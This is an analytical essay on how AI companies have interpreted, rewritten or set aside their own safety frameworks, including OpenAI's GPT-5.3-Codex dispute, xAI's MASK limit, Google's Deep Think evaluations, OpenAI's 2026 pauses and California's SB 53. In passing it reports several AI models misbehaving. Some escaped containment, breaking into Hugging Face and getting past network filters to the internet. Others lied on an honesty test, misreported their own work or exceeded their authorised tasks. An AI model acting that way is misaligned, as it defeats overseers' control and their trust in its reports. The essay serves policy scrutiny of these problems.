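A limited search found no case in which an AI company publicly lowered its safeguards under a competitor clause. Since 2025, several companies have found their own rules burdensome, but they mostly responded by saying the rule did not apply or by rewriting it. In 2026, OpenAI also stopped some of its most valuable work for safety reasons.

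The lack of a public case is some evidence that OpenAI has not used its clause, because its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to acknowledge any use. But rivals can also influence OpenAI's safeguards less visibly. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. It must consider, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", which includes rivals' dangerous models and what the public knows about their safeguards. A careless rival could therefore help persuade the committee that weaker safeguards are enough, and OpenAI would not have to announce it. There is no known case of this either, but outsiders would probably not hear of one.

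### The condition OpenAI read into its rule

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a new coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, which means it could make large-scale hacking much easier. OpenAI wasn't sure the model had reached this level, but chose to be cautious because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests and OpenAI could not rule it out.

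At the High level, the framework requires tighter security and safeguards against misuse. Before "large-scale internal deployment", it also requires safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model that works against its developer, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to an outside computer.

OpenAI did not claim to have adequate safeguards of this last kind. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which did not meet the required standard for preventing harm. In a note in the card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI had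 no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes.

The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI can reply that the only misalignment danger described in that row depends on autonomy, so the safeguards would have no purpose without it.

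The critics' reading fits the rest of the framework better. The framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments OpenAI can make when it reports on its safeguards against a misaligned model. That suggests OpenAI should have made its case about autonomy in such a report, with evidence, rather than treating it as a reason no report was needed.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who found the text unambiguous. Calvin complained that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work.

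According to the system card, US government testers found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making new discoveries in hacking tasks after tens of hours. This doesn't show that the model can plan and carry out a severe attack alone, but it is a reason to be less confident than OpenAI.

OpenAI treated two uncertainties about the model in opposite ways. It could not rule out that the model had High-level hacking ability, so it assumed the model did. It also could not reliably measure the model's autonomy, but it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment that the model fell short of the High level. Assuming that the model had reached that level would have required safeguards that OpenAI did not yet have.

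The competitor clause would have been little help, because OpenAI's problem was its own unready safeguards rather than a careless rival. If the framework had let OpenAI postpone a safeguard for 90 days with board approval, the company might have done so, and the public record would then show one formal use of an exception instead of an argument about wording.

In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards. The break-in made the danger look more real, but it doesn't settle what the February rule required.

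### Two disputes at xAI and Google

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes two similar cases. Gallagher wrote it on behalf of the Midas Project, so both accounts come from a critic, and the companies might describe the events differently.

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework with an unusually clear limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they don't believe. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

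xAI's limit on the MASK score was supposed to reduce the risk of losing control of a model, and Gallagher argues that this risk is greater for models that act on their own, as coding agents do. Programmers also depend on an honest account of what the agent changed. xAI may have thought the score irrelevant because a coding tool gets few questions like those in MASK, but Gallagher mentions no exemption for coding models in xAI's text.

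The framework's vagueness made this argument easier to make. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found that xAI had not tied its numerical limits to particular threats or safeguards. A company that hasn't written down what a limit is for can decide afterward which models it covers. xAI later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. The limit may have pushed xAI to make the model more honest, or xAI may have done just enough to pass the test.

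Google's dispute was about testing. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later said that further safety evaluations had confirmed that the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

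This inference is plausible but unproven. The comparison of scores may also exaggerate the change, because the previous version of Deep Think might already have done much better than ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. And if Google carried out the further evaluations, it may have kept its promise to evaluate, even though outsiders had nothing to check. But Google's first answer doesn't work even if it was accurate, because the promise covers any material increase in performance, whether or not the underlying model is new.

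Critics say OpenAI, xAI and Google each departed from a rule, while the companies say they did not. On either account, none of the three formally invoked an exception.

### The security standard Anthropic changed

In May 2025, Anthropic instead narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude more threats from its own employees, eight days before activating it. A critic pointed out that Anthropic had not said how many employees could use "systems that process model weights". Weights are the numbers that make a model work, so anyone who copies them has the model. If most technical staff could use such systems, the exclusion was large.

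Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, has since described confusion about the old standard. Some people at the company believed it required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it had never covered sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably met this lower standard even without some of its most ambitious new controls.

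On the stricter reading, Anthropic removed a requirement it would probably have missed, just before it took effect, while on the looser reading it clarified a badly written sentence. Either way, Anthropic published the change, so outsiders could compare the two versions. Users of GPT-5.3-Codex had no revised version to compare, because OpenAI left its framework unchanged and used a separate document to explain what it had meant.

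### Pressure on the people who judge the threshold

Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has described how the difficulty of following a rule can affect the decision about whether it applies. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the capabilities that would trigger the next level of safeguards.

People at Anthropic generally understood that level to require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this within about two years except by pausing AI development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore have severely damaged the company. Karnofsky also thought it would have done the public little good. There was similar pressure to say that the safeguards were on track. But Karnofsky does not believe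 Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

Suppose a company regards failing to act on a real danger as a loss of 100. If acting means a loss of 10, the company should declare the threshold crossed as soon as it thinks the chance of danger is above 10%. If acting means a long pause and a loss of 90, it will wait until it is 90% sure. Its scientists could run the same tests and report the same results in both cases, but the company would declare a model with a 50% chance of being dangerous over the threshold only in the first case.

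Karnofsky's account is good evidence that the pressure existed, because Karnofsky was well placed to notice it and the admission does not flatter Anthropic. The account is weaker evidence that the pressure distorted any decision, because Karnofsky denies that it led to an unreasonable one. That denial is not conclusive, since people inside an organisation may not notice which borderline judgments they would have made differently without the pressure. Karnofsky had also argued for the new policy for about a year, and so had a reason to stress the old one's faults.

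Two of Anthropic's decisions fit the account. In May 2025, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards without proof that its model needed them. The safeguards were ambitious but achievable, so it was practical to be cautious. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. Under its new policy, reaching the threshold no longer automatically led to a pause. But models had also become more capable, and Anthropic had changed the definition of the threshold twice, so the end of the automatic pause may not explain the decision.

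The old policy had included an exception, a competitor clause, since October 2024. Karnofsky doubted that using it would have done any good. Karnofsky expected little public alarm and thought other developers would have learned that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Anthropic therefore had a written exception that one of its leading policy designers did not want it to use. A company in that position faces nearly the same pressure as one with no exception.

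A more usable exception would make it easier for a company to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. A company that declared the danger and then used the exception would still go ahead without the safeguards, so the model would be no safer, but outsiders would know about it and could respond.

A strict rule can still be useful. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to "jailbreak", or trick into giving dangerous help. That work needed many departments to cooperate, and a public commitment helped persuade those with other priorities. He objects mainly to targets that a company cannot realistically reach.

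### When OpenAI stopped work

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that no leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a safety policy. Gallagher cites a similar 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued that companies would easily discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the expense. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI stopped work several times.

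| When (2026) | What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | New kinds of failure that its tests had missed |
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools | Its research environments were not secure enough |
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Time to strengthen security and monitoring |
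| On hold on 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | It wanted more evidence that its models were aligned |
| Late September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had reached the live internet |
| 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short in alignment tests |

The first row comes from *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* and the next three from *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, both published by OpenAI in 2026. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks, often by running code or using other tools, and improves based on the rewards it receives.

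OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI also acted while Anthropic, a close rival, carried on. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Anthropic's decision to continue wouldn't have satisfied OpenAI's competitor clause, because a company that keeps training may still have good safeguards. But OpenAI accepted the kind of competitive disadvantage that such clauses are meant to prevent.

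It is less clear whether OpenAI fully followed its framework. On 7 August, it decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI kept many Astra projects paused but continued some training and evaluation that met its new security requirements.

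In February, OpenAI had treated a model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The same approach to Astra would have meant a full halt until the Critical safeguards were specified. OpenAI had also said that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it had not yet done so on 18 August. In its defence, OpenAI could point out that the evidence was preliminary, and that the framework requires extra safeguards, not a halt, for a model that is only forecast to reach Critical. It could also argue that its new requirements were the Critical safeguards.

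The September pause had a clearer trigger. OpenAI had written a safety case, an argument from stated assumptions that an activity is safe. One assumption was that the model in training could not reach the live internet. On 20 September, an agent found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused the other work until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

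According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models by early October, this time without internet access. The company's testing agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected its training systems to the outside.

A safety case like this requires the company to stop when one of its stated conditions fails, whereas a competitor clause lets it continue with less protection. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring procedure also requires staff to pause a training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

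OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for reasons outside the framework's capability thresholds. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", referring to the company's standards rather than to a particular rule that forbade the release. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers did not wait long for a replacement.

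The pauses show that OpenAI was willing to give up time and money for safety, which counts against the prediction that companies will always put speed first. They are weaker evidence that written commitments restrained the company. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's models had already escaped its control, and it also had lawsuits, regulators and its own security to consider. In February, the missing safeguards were meant to address a danger that OpenAI had not yet seen in practice. That difference may explain its behaviour better than the framework's wording does.

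### How California's law changes the choice

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, shortly before the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Nolan explains that the law requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and bans misleading statements about compliance. Companies that break their safety promises can now be fined, whereas before they faced only criticism. Gallagher gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation.

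The law doesn't affect every way out of a commitment equally.

| What the company does | Likely position under SB 53 | Remaining drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a written exception properly | It is following its framework | It may have to admit the use publicly |
| Breaks the rule | It risks a fine, and a further one if it misleads people about it | Bad publicity |
| Says that the rule did not apply | It depends on whether the state accepts that reading | A public dispute |
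| Changes the rule first | It can follow the new version | Criticism for weakening the policy |
| Keeps the strict rule in a separate voluntary document | The law may not cover that document | Critics may compare the two |

SB 53 gives companies a reason to write exceptions into their frameworks. If a company used to miss deadlines quietly, its lawyers may now advise it to add a clause that permits delays. Formal uses of exceptions could then rise and breaches fall, even if safeguards are late just as often. The law also gives companies a reason to amend their rules before a release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 basically lets a company adopt whatever voluntary plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

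The fine is small for a leading company. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, so it earned $1 million about every 26 minutes. Avoiding a fine that size would rarely justify delaying an important model by even a day. The EU AI Act's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million for a company with the same revenue. But a company found to have broken its own safety promises could also lose customers and staff, so the total deterrent is larger than the fine.

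Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. Gallagher calls the legal document much thinner because it defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. If that is accurate, Anthropic could drop the pause from its voluntary policy in February 2026 without changing its legal commitments.

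OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise covers the company's duties under the California and EU laws. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, but in some cases it also covers internal use where a model might get around oversight, which was the risk at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. So the law may still cover that risk when a company writes a separate compliance document, but it may not cover the more specific promises that critics want to enforce. In Nolan's account, OpenAI did not defend itself on this ground and relied on its reading of the Preparedness Framework.

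Gallagher wants an independent body to write minimum standards, because an auditor who checks a company against a weak framework will probably find that the company complied. The policy writer Dean Ball thinks SB 53's flexibility may be a strength, because the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to choose the best safeguards. Both could be right, because a regulator could let companies choose their safeguards and still decide what their existing promises mean.

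OpenAI's reading of its own framework would be an obvious first case for California. If the state accepted it, other developers would learn that they can wait until the day they release a model to explain an ambiguous rule. If the state rejected it, developers would have a stronger reason to write down the exceptions they expect to need. In February, the state Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.
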